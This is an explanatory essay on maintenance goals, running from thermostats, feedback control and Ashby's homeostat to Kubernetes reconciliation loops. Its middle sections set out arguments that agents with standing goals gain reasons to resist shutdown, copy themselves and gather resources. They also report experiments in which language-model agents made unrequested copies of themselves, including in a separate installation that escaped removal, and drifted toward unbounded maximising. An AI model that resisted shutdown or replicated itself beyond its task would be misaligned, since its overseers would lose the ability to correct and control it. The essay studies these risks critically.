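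Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, use no rewards. They study the goal of reaching a target state, to which other temporal-logic goals can be reduced. At stage k, their algorithm assumes that every possible event has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ. If the assumption is correct, the policy it learns is within 1/2ᵏ of the best, with a chance of error of at most 1/2ᵏ. If the rarest event in the environment has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the assumption is correct from stage 10 onwards. The chances of error have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many of the later stages fail, and after some stage every policy the algorithm produces is exactly optimal. But an operator who doesn't know how rare the rarest event is can't tell whether training has reached that stage.

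## How thermostats and other feedback regulators hold a condition

A room thermostat pursues a maintenance goal with no end date and needs no training, beliefs or plans to do so. It measures the temperature, compares it with the one the occupant chose, turns the heater on or off, and measures again. Engineers call this feedback control, because each action depends on the measured results of earlier ones.

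### Switching a heater on and off

A simple thermostat has a sensor, a set point (the chosen temperature) and a switch. The error is the set point minus the sensor's reading. When the error is large enough, the switch turns the heater on.

Suppose the set point is 20 °C and it is 5 °C outside. The room loses 100 W for every degree it is warmer than the outdoors, so staying at 20 °C takes 1,500 W. The heater gives 3,000 W when on, and a surplus of 1,000 W warms the room by one degree in ten minutes. Near 20 °C, the room therefore warms by 0.15 °C a minute with the heater on and cools at the same rate with it off.

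A thermostat that switched at exactly 20 °C would turn the heater on and off constantly and wear it out, so designers make the heater turn on at a slightly lower temperature than it turns off. If it turns on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C, it goes through four or five cycles an hour. With a gap of 0.1 °C, it would go through 45 cycles an hour.

A thermostat's behavior is close to the reactive maintenance goal M(p), except that the thermostat's sensor is part of the feedback loop. The thermostat measures the temperature continuously and heats in bursts, each of which is a bounded task.

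### Proportional and integral control

A controller can also vary the heater's power. A proportional controller sets it by the formula

u = K(r − y)

where u is the power, r is the set point, y is the measured temperature and K is a constant called the gain. Suppose K is 500 W per degree. At 20 °C the error is zero, so the heater gives no heat and the room cools. It settles where the heat supplied equals the heat lost:

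500(20 − y) = 100(y − 5)

The solution is y = 17.5 °C. The room stays 2.5 °C too cold as long as the weather stays the same, because the heater would turn off without an error.

A higher gain reduces the error, to 1 °C with K = 1,400 and 0.5 °C with K = 2,900, but never to zero. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, describes this as a general limit of error feedback used by itself, which can reduce the final error only with high gain. When a sensor lags behind the room's temperature, high gain also makes the heater overshoot in both directions.

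An integral term removes the steady error. It adds up past errors:

u = K(r − y) + Kᵢ × (the sum of the errors so far)

Suppose the controller with K = 500 also keeps a running total, to which it adds 100 W per degree of error every ten minutes. Starting from 17.5 °C, the room warms up as follows:

| Time | Temperature | Power from the proportional term | Power from the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
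| Start | 17.50 °C | 1,250 W | 0 W |
| 1 hour | 19.14 °C | 430 W | 1,066 W |
| 2 hours | 19.77 °C | 114 W | 1,386 W |
| 4 hours | 19.98 °C | 8 W | 1,492 W |

The total stops changing only when the error is zero, so the room can settle only at 20 °C. By then the total supplies the full 1,500 W.

The heater then keeps running even though the temperature is correct. The agent programs described earlier do nothing while their condition holds, which suits a server that mostly stays up by itself. A room that is always losing heat needs constant heating, so under integral control the work can't be counted as separate repairs. An on-off thermostat heats in separate bursts, but it lets the temperature swing by a degree.

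Integral control removes the error from a constant load, but it can't prevent the initial error from each new disturbance. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, give the example of a cow. A centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, its skin senses the cold and its blood temperature rises without falling first. Conant and Ashby call control by error "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation". That seems too harsh, because a regulator that senses causes can respond only to the causes it senses. A heating system with an outdoor thermometer can adjust for a cold night before the house cools, but not for an open window, while an indoor thermostat eventually responds to both.

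### What a regulator has to contain

The running total is a simple case of the internal model principle, which control theorists developed in the 1970s. In Wonham's informal version, a good controller incorporates a model of the dynamics that generate the signals it has to track. The formal version covers stable systems in which the outside world affects the controller only through the error, so the controller runs by itself while the error is zero. If such a controller regulates perfectly, and its behaviour over time determines the state of the outside world, then it contains a faithful copy of the outside world's dynamics.

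In the heated-room example, the outdoor temperature stays at 5 °C, and the copy is a running total of the error, which stays the same while the error is zero. If the outdoor temperature instead falls by 0.6 °C every hour, the room stays 0.1 °C too cold, because the total has to keep growing and grows only when there is an error. A second running total, which adds up the first, could remove this error too.

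"Model" has a weak sense in the internal model principle. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024), argues that a bicycle's suspension spring meets the formal conditions for a model because its length tracks the height of the ground under the wheel. But nobody can use the spring to predict the ground ahead. Thobani proposes that a real model must make predictions that someone or something can use.

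The law of requisite variety concerns the number of responses a regulator needs. It comes from Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, cybernetics being the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Variety is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, write the law as

V(E′) ≥ V(E) − V(R)

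where V(E) is the variety of the environment, V(R) is the variety of the regulator, and V(E′) is the variety left in the outcome. Suppose something knocks a dial to any of eight positions, and a regulator can turn it back by either zero notches or one. The dial can then end up in at least four different positions. In base-2 logarithms, 3 − 1 = 2. To return the dial to the same position every time, the regulator needs eight responses.

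The law assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the regulator responds to them identically. A thermostat needs only two actions to handle many kinds of weather because the occupant accepts a range of temperatures and the same burst of heat offsets a cold night or a draught.

The Conant-Ashby theorem is the best known of these results, mainly for the claim in its title. In the proof, S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's action, and the two together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are:

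H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

1. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes chooses an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another.
2. It could lower the entropy by always choosing the outcome that is more common overall, so it isn't optimal.
3. In any given state, all the actions an optimal regulator might choose therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without loss.

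The simplest optimal regulator therefore assigns a single action to each state of the system, which is why Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system.

This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, and dismiss these as unnecessarily complex. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof also assumes that the regulator knows the exact state of the system. The function from the system's state to the regulator's action can also be constant. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and a "model" of the hole's location, although its angle does not depend on where the hole is.

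A regulator can also achieve low entropy and still fail at its task. A reader of Wentworth's post gave the example of a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish, where a regulator that does nothing gets the same outcome every time and so can count as optimal. Writers still take the theorem at face value. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for example, accepts that internal models are necessary for regulation and describes a thermostat as containing a model of room temperature.

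Wentworth also proved a stronger version for a regulator that must store information before it receives its task. If the possible tasks are varied enough and the regulator stores no more than it needs, that information must be equivalent to a full probability distribution over the system's states. A thermostat's task never changes, so this result doesn't require it to have a model.

### The homeostat

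A thermostat wired backwards will keep heating a room that is already too warm. In 1948 the psychiatrist Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could recover from faults of this kind.

Ashby's homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The angle of each magnet controlled the current its unit sent to the other three, so each magnet's movement affected the others. Depending on the strength and direction of the connections, the magnets either settled in the centre or swung away from it faster and faster.

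The four angles stood for what Ashby called essential variables, the quantities that an organism must keep within limits to survive. Di Paolo (2006), in a lecture on these ideas, defines adaptive behaviour as behaviour that helps keep essential variables within viable limits.

When a magnet swung more than about 45 degrees from the centre, a stepping switch moved to its next position and changed the unit's connections. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, which made 390,625 combinations, and Ashby took the values from a table of random numbers. The switches kept moving until the magnets stayed within their limits. Ashby called this ultrastability, in which a fast loop corrects ordinary disturbances and a slow loop rewires the fast one when it fails.

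In one test with a single unit of the homeostat, Ashby reversed a connection and the magnet became unstable, but the first new setting made it stable again. After a second reversal, three settings failed before a fourth worked. In another test, he joined two magnets with a glass fibre, a complication he hadn't thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat reached a stable setting again, but became unstable when he removed the fibre.

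This method needs time, and the system has to survive its failed attempts. Ashby compared the homeostat with an autopilot connected to an aircraft's controls the wrong way round. An ordinary autopilot would keep making a roll worse, while an ultrastable one would try new connections once the roll became extreme. That would help at high altitude but perhaps not during a landing. Random search also becomes slow when many settings have to be right at once. If each setting has a one-in-two chance of being correct, four will all be correct one time in 16, but thirty only about one time in a billion.

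### Running indefinitely without a plan

A thermostat can run for decades without planning because the same few actions keep working. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) formalize this by calling a device a good regulator if it and its surroundings have a set of acceptable joint states that the system never leaves once inside. Their example of an acceptable range is a room temperature between 19 °C and 25 °C. This is the same idea as the inductive invariant in the proof about the log-writing program, and it has the same limits.

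The thermostat doesn't have to decide what to measure or look for new ways to heat the room. It also can't resist being switched off. Its only input is temperature, so it can't detect someone reaching for the power switch. It has no representation of what would happen to the room if the thermostat were off, and neither of its two possible actions would stop anyone from switching it off.

Of these limits, the narrow set of actions probably matters most. The homeostat didn't plan either, but it kept any setting that brought the magnets back, regardless of why it worked. If one of its settings had locked the power on, and that had helped, it would have kept that setting. A capable planner given a standing goal may have far more actions available, including some that affect its own shutdown.

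### Where feedback fails

A feedback regulator controls its sensor's reading, so it holds the actual condition only while that reading is accurate. If the on-off thermostat's sensor sticks at 18 °C, the heater stays on and the room approaches 35 °C. If it sticks at 21 °C, the heater never turns on and the room falls towards 5 °C. Smaller faults are harder to notice. With a sensor that reads one degree low, an integral controller shows an error of zero while holding the room at 21 °C, one degree too warm. In an ultrastable machine, a reading stuck outside the limits would make the slow loop discard every setting, including the good ones.

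A disturbance can also be too large for the heater to offset. The 3,000 W heater can keep the room at most 30 °C warmer than the outdoors, so no controller can hold 20 °C when it is colder than −10 °C outside. At −20 °C, the room falls to 10 °C with the heater at full power. While the room is at 10 °C, an integral controller keeps adding 1,000 W to its running total every ten minutes, or 48,000 W in eight hours. If the weather then turns mild, the heater stays at full power for hours after the room has passed 20 °C. Engineers call this integral windup and usually prevent it by capping the total.

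Some conditions have no sensor. A software control loop can measure a server's response time, but it has no comparable reading for whether the server is secure. An operator could regulate the number of security alerts per day instead, but making the detector less sensitive lowers that number as effectively as removing intruders does. An intruder who sets off no alerts also adds nothing to the error that the regulator corrects, and controlling the alert count more precisely doesn't fix this.

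### A two-level scheme for language-model agents

Wang and colleagues propose applying Ashby's two levels to language-model agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands or using other tools and reading the results. As the results pile up, the original instructions become a small part of the text the agent works from, and the agent can drift towards an easier goal, such as getting the current test to pass.

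Their fast loop for coding agents shows the agent the original specification again every 20 to 50 steps, with lists of finished work, remaining work and failing requirements. If the list of failing requirements doesn't shrink over several consecutive checks, the slow loop reformulates the goal or asks a person for help. They also recommend monitoring an agent's recent actions for repetition, because they find that coding agents don't notice being stuck in a cycle of edits and failed tests. Such an agent resembles the wrongly connected autopilot.

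Their position paper has no experiments, so it provides no evidence that the scheme works or that 20 to 50 steps is a good interval. It reports that parts of the fast loop are increasingly common in agents that handle long tasks, but the slow loop "remains largely unimplemented".

The homeostat's slow loop changed the connections between its units but left the limits where Ashby had set them. In the new scheme, which Wang and his co-authors present as Ashby's, the slow loop can change the limits too. If an agent kept missing a target of 99.9% uptime, a slow loop like the homeostat's would make it try another way of running the server, while theirs could also lower the target to 99%. Their scheme has some protection against this, since the slow loop can ask a person what to do, and a research agent would have to justify any change to its question and get explicit confirmation. For a maintenance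 goal, it seems safer to let the agent change its methods freely and leave changes to the target to the operator.

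## Whether a standing goal gives a capable agent reasons to protect itself

A capable planner told to keep a room at 20 °C might have a reason to resist being switched off, which a thermostat can't do. If the room goes cold whenever the planner is off, the planner has to stay on to meet its goal. But similar reasoning may apply to goals that do have an end, so it isn't obvious that the planner's reason comes from its goal having no end.

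### The argument for self-protection

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues that an agent whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays no chess while it is off. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), an earlier essay, considers a robot that values winning as many chess games as possible. The robot would have reasons to prevent anyone from unplugging it, store its data in several places, copy itself, and acquire money and computing power. It would also resist a change to its goal, such as an instruction to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects an agent to act on them unless its design explicitly counteracts them.

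An agent can have reasons to protect itself without valuing its own survival. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, assumes only that the agent has a goal that extends into the future and could help to achieve it later. A software agent might not mind which copy of it survives, as long as something with the same goal does. An agent that keeps a server up would then have no reason to resist a replacement that it trusted to do the job equally well, but it might not trust one. Omohundro expects such agents to be surer of their own commitment to a goal than of anyone else's.

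The chess robot always has more games to win, whereas a maintenance goal only asks for things to stay as they are, which seems more modest. But Bostrom also describes an agent that cares about nothing outside one small region, such as its home planet. It could still gather resources from far beyond that region to build stronger and stronger defences around it. If resources kept getting cheaper, this might continue indefinitely, even though each new defence added less than the last. (Bostrom adds that an agent without cheap ways to get resources, or with equally powerful competitors, may not find this worthwhile.)

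The arithmetic of "always" explains why the defences might never be finished. Any constant risk of an outage makes one certain in the long run. If the agent instead halves the yearly risk every year, starting from 1%, the chance that the server never goes down is about 98%. An agent that maximises the chance of □p, "always p", therefore has to look for plans in which the risk keeps shrinking. One of the risks is that somebody switches the agent off. (If no such plan exists, every plan scores zero and the goal gives the agent no reason to prefer any of them.)

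### Jobs that are never certain to be finished

Achievement goals may not avoid this problem, even though they appear to give the agent a stopping point. Bostrom argued that an agent told to make 32 paperclips could always use more resources to check that it had really made 32 that met the specification, and then to check again.

Suppose the agent has made its paperclips and thinks there is a 1% chance it has miscounted, and that each recount halves this chance. The first recount raises its chance of success by 0.5 percentage points, the second by 0.25, and the tenth by about 0.001. The gain never reaches zero, so an agent that maximises its chance of success, and has no better way to raise it, keeps counting.

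Bostrom's argument depends on the agent seeing no relevant downside to recounting. If it considers each recount as bad as losing 0.01 points of its chance of success, it stops after six. In a discussion of *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's later book, one reader objected that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimising. That may be true, but the operator pays the bill, so the agent stops early only if its goal takes the cost into account or the operator can cut off the supply.

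A deadline doesn't solve the problem either. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses the example of the enchanted broomstick in Disney's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which has to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick gets a score of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m. and 0 otherwise. Even when the cauldron looks full, the broomstick's cameras or memory could be faulty, so another bucket always makes success slightly more likely. If the broomstick maximises its expected score, it keeps pouring until the deadline and floods the workshop, because nothing limits how much water it pours before then.

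Drexler recounts that Marvin Minsky made a similar point in about 1990. Playing the best possible game of chess is a narrow goal, but turning all available resources into chess-playing machinery would serve it.

Arbital's remedy is to have the broomstick accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. It can then carry out one such plan and stop. But it could still choose to flood the workshop, because that plan also has more than a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. Every component would have to be limited in the same way, because a part that improved its use of memory "as far as possible" would bring the problem back.

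The belief-desire-intention programs described earlier have a stopping rule of this kind. They drop an achievement goal when they believe they have achieved it. Their database either contains that belief or doesn't, so a remaining doubt of 0.001% can't keep the goal active. Bostrom's reply therefore applies to maximising the chance of an achievement, not to achievement goals as agent programmers define them.

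Language models sometimes keep working after they have succeeded. In *SimulCost* (2026), a benchmark in which they choose settings for physics simulations, models sometimes reached an acceptable result early but kept searching for the "optimal solution", even though they had been told that every attempt added to the cost. The benchmark's experts classed this as misunderstanding the instructions, and they also found models that stopped too soon. The extra searching is at most weak evidence for endless checking, since these models were looking for a better answer rather than doubting the one they had.

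### What makes the difference

An agent's reasons for protecting itself could come from the form of its goal, how hard it optimises, or the range of actions open to it. We can separate the first two by comparing "maximise the chance that the server never goes down" with "keep the server up for 99.9% of this month, then stop".

Suppose that the month has 30 days, and that the daily chance of an outage long enough to miss the monthly target is 0.01% while the agent is running and 0.4% while it is off. The operator may switch the agent off at various times:

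| Operator switches the agent off | Chance of meeting the monthly target |
|---|---|
| After day 40 | 99.7% |
| After day 20 | 95.9% |
| After day 10 | 92.2% |

The agent has no reason to prevent a shutdown after day 40, because its task will be over by then. If it maximises its chance of success, it has a reason to prevent a shutdown after day 20, which would lower that chance by 3.8 percentage points. If a 95% chance is enough, it can accept a shutdown after day 20 but not one after day 10. Giving the goal an end date and a good-enough chance of success therefore removes most of the agent's reasons to protect itself, but not all of them.

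The operator could also count an order to stop as successful completion of the task, as in "keep the server up until I tell you otherwise". That removes the agent's reason to resist the order, but it can give the agent a reason to seek it. If the agent maximises its chance of success, it gains from getting the operator to say stop early, because the order guarantees success. This doesn't apply to an agent that needs only a 95% chance of success and already has it.

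An agent that accepts a 95% chance of success may still have to keep adding protections indefinitely if its goal is for the server never to go down. With a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of an unbroken record drops below 95% in the sixth year. To stay above 95% for ever, the agent has to keep lowering the risk, just as a maximiser does. With a bounded goal, only a maximiser has reason to add every extra safeguard, and even its effort ends at the deadline.

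*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential* argues for goals with a set point, like a thermostat's, on the grounds that they are bounded, since too much is as bad as too little and returns diminish near the target. A set point does rule out heating the room without limit, but it doesn't limit the agent's effort. An agent that maximises the chance of the room being at exactly 20 °C can still add thermometers, spare heaters and guards forever.

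These reasons matter only if the agent can act on them. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) objects to Omohundro's example on the grounds that a chess program can't plan outside its search space. An ordinary chess program chooses among legal moves, and no legal move protects its power supply. This is a good objection for chess programs and thermostats, but it is less convincing for an agent that keeps a server up. That job may require the agent to restart programs, add machines and change who has access, which are also the actions it would need to protect itself.

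Whether an agent can protect itself at all therefore depends mostly on its range of actions. If the agent has broad powers, the other two features determine how much self-protection is worthwhile. Giving such an agent the goal "keep p true for ever" is dangerous even if it doesn't maximise, while "make 32 paperclips" is dangerous only if it does.

### Bounded tasks and their overseer

Drexler's case for bounded services relies on the form of the goal, but he still expects software to need protection. In his scheme, separate security services protect the software's integrity and make it possible to upgrade and replace the software instead of simply preserving it. An agent that repairs servers then doesn't need to guard itself, but keeping the system secure is still a maintenance goal, assigned to the security services.

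Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) proposes a single, very capable artificial general intelligence (AGI) that pursues limited, short-term goals its users give it. The alternative is a "Sovereign", which makes its own long-term plans. The example of a task is to paint all cars pink without turning everything within reach into pink-painted cars. Because this task is bounded, it ends once every car is pink. Factories will soon have made more cars in other colours, and somebody has to notice and give the order again.

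*Task AGI* lists several advantages of such a system. The system can ask its users questions before and during a task, and it needs only enough power for that task. Curing cancer without harming the patients is hard to specify, but may be easier to specify than everything people value. The hope is to reduce the safety problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The main drawback, according to *Task AGI*, is that users keep control of a very powerful tool and may be tempted to misuse it.

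Limiting the system's powers is harder than it looks. According to Yudkowsky's *Limited AGI*, becoming more capable is useful "in all sorts of places" inside such a system, and a designer would have to prevent that improvement in each place.

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, raised an objection that applies directly to monitoring. Many services may well be bounded, but something has to combine them and assign their work. To carry out and monitor complex plans, this overseer would probably need arbitrarily long training episodes. If it pursued a goal of its own over that time, it could use all the bounded services to achieve that goal.

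Ngo guessed that Drexler would reply that the overseer could also be built out of bounded services. They would then disagree about whether such an overseer could compete with a unified one. Ngo doubted it, because many complex tasks don't divide neatly. For example, writing the comments required Ngo to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it throughout.

How serious Ngo's objection is for maintenance depends on what the overseer has to do. A timer that starts a server check every hour runs indefinitely, but it doesn't plan and doesn't need to. An overseer that decides how many machines to buy for next year, or which unusual events might be connected, does need to think long-term. The objection seems right about overseers of that kind, but it shows only that some part of the system has to think long-term, and a person could do that.

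In the comments on Shah's summary of Drexler's report, the researcher Wei Dai asked what would stop a bounded planning service from producing a dangerous plan to cure cancer. The service finishes when it delivers the plan, but the plan might involve deceiving anyone who could interfere. Shah agreed that the troublesome subgoals would then be "one level up", in the plan instead of the service. He thought they would be easier to find and fix there, and would appear only if somebody had asked for a plan that maximised the outcome.

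A service that runs for only a few minutes could write a plan for keeping a server up for ten years, and that plan could include steps to stop anyone from shutting down the system that carries it out. A person who reads the plan first can reject those steps, but no one has that chance if another program carries out the plan automatically.

### Language models with a service to keep running

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether language-model agents would copy themselves while looking after a service. Each agent was itself the service it was looking after, and it ran on a cluster, a group of machines that can run several copies of a program at once. Nobody told it to make copies. They tested 21 models ten times in each of two settings, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning as separate models.

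In the overload setting, the service became too slow, and the agent's task was complete once it had restored a healthy state. In the termination setting, an automated process gradually removed copies of the service, and the agent's mission was to keep the service continuously available. Zhang and colleagues measured how often an agent made more copies than its task required. The results for six of the models were:

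| Model | Excess copies: overload | Excess copies: termination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% of runs | 0% |
| QwQ-32b | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

Across all 21 models, agents made too many copies in 71 of 210 runs under overload and in 67 of 210 under threat of termination. Although the totals were similar, the threat greatly changed which models did this. In 25 of the termination runs, the agent set up a separate installation that the automated process wasn't removing.

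This is poor evidence that the agent had a reason to protect itself, because the experimenters counted that separate installation as completing the task. The agent and the service were the same thing, so following the instruction and preserving itself required the same actions. In a more informative test, the agent would look after some other service, and only the agent would be threatened. The goal also wasn't purely a maintenance goal, since the instructions described when the task would be complete.

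A variation on the overload setting comes closer to isolating self-preservation. The experimenters first forbade four of the agents to use the cluster's resources. They then also warned them that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. The number of runs, out of ten, in which each agent copied itself was:

| Model | Standard | With the ban | With the ban and the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
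| o4-mini | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32b | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Zhang and colleagues treat o4-mini's result as a sign that pressure to survive can override a constraint. It made excess copies in two runs after the warning and in none before it. With only ten runs, differences this small could easily be chance, and the other three models didn't respond to the warning at all. The ban itself had a much larger effect, at least on two of the models. (The paper's text describes the Claude models as having stopped copying themselves entirely, but its own figures show this only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.)

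Some agents kept reading the service's measurements until they ran out of time, without ever deciding to act. The paper links this repeated checking to conflicting instructions and unclear readings. In other runs, checking helped. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, Qwen3-8b made excess copies in 50% of overload runs, compared with 70% without it, and in one run it checked whether its new copy was working before deciding whether to add more. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

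Other experiments test whether a model keeps to a bounded goal at all. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models long-running tasks, including homeostatic ones, in which the aim is to keep quantities near a target and too much is as bad as too little. The models seemed to balance several bounded objectives at first, but under sustained interaction they drifted towards maximising a single measure without limit. A follow-up, *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, reports that the models do this "occasionally".

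Omohundro and Bostrom assume an agent that reasons correctly from its goal, and conclude that it would protect itself. A model that drifts in this way no longer pursues the goal it was given, so an operator can't rely on a carefully bounded instruction alone. The drift appears over long runs, which is also a reason to keep each run short.

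## Splitting maintenance into triggered, bounded tasks

An operator can keep each of an agent's runs short by having an ordinary program do the monitoring and giving the agent only the repairs. For example, "keep the server up" becomes "the server is down, so get it running within an hour", a task the program starts whenever a check fails. Each of the agent's goals then has an end, although the monitoring has to continue for as long as anyone needs the server.

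### Six parts and how each can fail

For a web server, the arrangement could look like this:

| Part | Takes in | Puts out | How it can fail without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | The server's response to a test request | "Up" or "down" | It stops running, or it tests a page that works while the checkout is broken |
| Trigger | Readings and a rule, such as "two failures in a row" | An alarm | Readings stay just inside the rule, or the alarm gets lost |
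| Dispatcher | The alarm | A task with instructions, permissions and a time limit | The task sits in a queue that nothing is emptying |
| Repair task | The instructions and access to the server | A changed server and a report | It crashes halfway, or reports success without fixing anything |
| Closing check | The server's response after the repair | "Close", "retry" or "call a person" | It confirms that the restart command ran, without testing the server |
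| Re-arming | The closed task | A trigger ready for the next failure | The alarm stays muted after the repair |

Failures in the detector and in re-arming are probably the most dangerous, because a server with a dead detector or an alarm left muted raises no alarms and so looks the same as a healthy one.

### The reconciliation loop

Kubernetes is widely used software for running applications on a cluster, a group of machines. *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes*, an account by Google engineers of the three systems, describes a pattern they share called the reconciliation loop. A program called a controller compares the desired state with the observed state and acts to make the observed state match the desired one. The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* uses a thermostat as an example.

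Suppose a user asks for three copies of a web server. O'Reilly's *Chapter 1. Introduction*, from a guide to programming Kubernetes, gives the general loop, which in this case becomes:

1. Read how many copies the user wants and how many are running.
2. Start any missing copies, or delete any surplus ones.
3. Record the new state.
4. Go back to step 1.

Each pass through steps 1 to 3 is a bounded task. The comparison in step 1 detects new failures and checks whether the last repair worked. It stays on during repairs, so nobody has to remember to switch it back on. Because the controller acts on what it observes and doesn't rely on a memory of earlier steps, it can usually restart after a crash and carry on.

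Kubernetes handles achievement goals in the same way. One of its controllers runs batch jobs that do some work and stop. These jobs depend on the controller's continuous loop, which marks each job as finished when it is done and keeps looking for new ones.

Kubernetes is designed on the assumption that a cluster may never reach a stable state, and that this doesn't matter as long as the controllers are running and able to make useful changes. *Cache-Consistent Dynamic Load Balancing for Kubernetes Controllers* (2026) describes a case where two copies of a controller can both manage the same object for a few milliseconds, and treats this as no major problem because the system only has to converge over time. That is reasonable when the goal is to keep a certain number of copies of a program running, since a controller can correct the number later, but not when the goal is to maintain a condition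 such as "nobody outside the company has read this database".

### Why comparing states survives a missed notice

Engineers call a program edge-triggered if it responds to changes and level-triggered if it responds to the current state. *Edge vs. Level triggered logic* (Hockin, 2017) traces the terms to computer hardware. A device that needed the processor's attention would send a pulse along a wire, and if the processor missed the pulse, the request was lost. The remedy was for the device to change the wire's voltage and hold it there until the processor responded.

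Controllers can miss notices too, because networks fail and programs have bugs. O'Reilly compares three designs. Suppose the user wants three copies of a server and the notice of the first crash gets lost. The last three columns show how many copies are running once each controller has responded:

| Time | Event | Acts only on notices | Compares states after each notice | Also compares every five minutes |
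|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | Start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 min | A copy crashes and the notice gets lost | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 min | Scheduled comparison | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 min | Another copy crashes and the notice arrives | 2 | 3 | 3 |

If a controller replaces one copy per notice and misses a notice, it stays one copy short forever. It can recover if it instead compares the desired and actual states, because the copy is still missing when it next looks. But if it looks only after a notice, it could stay one copy short for a long time when notices are rare, so Kubernetes controllers typically also compare states on a schedule. They still use notices to respond quickly, since checking everything constantly would be slow in a large cluster. Kubebuilder's *What is a Controller* explains that the repair function receives only the object's name, not what happened to it, so it has to read the current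 state.

This works only for failures that leave a lasting difference. If an intruder copies a database without changing it, a later comparison will not detect the copying.

Controllers can also mistakenly depend on passing events. *Sieve* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested ten popular controllers by crashing them, showing them out-of-date information, or hiding changes from them, and found 46 new bugs. One controller, for the Cassandra database, deleted a storage volume only if it had seen a temporary mark on the copy of the database that used the volume. When the testers hid the mark, the controller never deleted the volume, even though it could still see that nothing was attached to it. *Garen* (2026) analysed 51 consistency bugs in Kubernetes controllers and reports that many remain unresolved, and that developers often reject fixes because they would slow the system down or break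 compatibility.

### Interrupted repairs and wrong targets

A repair that stops halfway can cause the next one to skip necessary steps. *Anvil* (Sun, Ma and colleagues) describes a controller that sets up ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other programs, by creating a network service, then a configuration, then the application itself. The controller skips the first two steps if the network service already exists. If it crashes just after creating the network service, the restarted controller never creates the configuration, however many times it runs, because it checks the result of one step instead of checking whether the whole condition holds.

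Their standard for controllers rules out bugs like this. For every state d that a user might ask for, it requires:

□(□desire(d) → ◇□match(d))

In this formula, desire(d) means that the user currently wants d, and match(d) means that the cluster matches it. If the request stops changing, the cluster must eventually match it and keep matching it. Sun and colleagues proved that three controllers meet this standard, assuming that faults eventually stop. This assumption is stronger than that of k-maintainability, which requires only k quiet steps at a time. But they point out that a controller can't predict whether a request will change, so one that meets the standard should also fulfil any request that stays the same for long enough. The same reasoning seems to apply to a long enough break in the faults. The formula sets no deadline, so it doesn't specify how long is enough.

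A reconciliation loop also restores the wrong state if its records are wrong. FINOS's *Declarative Workload Orchestration* warns that a controller with too many permissions may keep restoring an unauthorised configuration and undo a person's attempts to remove it.

In *Mutiny! How does Kubernetes fail, and what can we do about it?*, Barletta, Cinque and colleagues (2024) ran about 9,000 experiments in which they tampered with the data that Kubernetes uses to manage a cluster. About 3% led to a system-wide failure. In one failure pattern, which has also occurred in practice, the copies of a program have the wrong label. A controller finds its copies by their labels, so it always counts too few and keeps starting more until they overload the cluster. Each pass the controller makes is bounded and follows its instructions, but nothing limits the number of passes.

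### How often to check

Suppose a server fails once in every 1,000 hours of running, on average, and a repair takes one hour. If a program checks the server every T hours, a failure waits T/2 hours on average before the next check finds it. The share of time that the server is up is then:

availability = 1,000/(1,000 + T/2 + 1)

| Time between checks | Average wait | Availability | Downtime in 30 days |
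|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 84 hours | 92.2% | 56 hours |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 98.7% | 9.2 hours |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 99.85% | 65 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 99.896% | 45.0 minutes |
| None (continuous) | 0 | 99.900% | 43.2 minutes |

Checking every five minutes instead of daily removes most of the downtime, and nearly all the rest is repair time. Five-minute checks still narrowly miss a 99.9% target on average. The operator could meet it by checking every seven seconds or making repairs three minutes faster.

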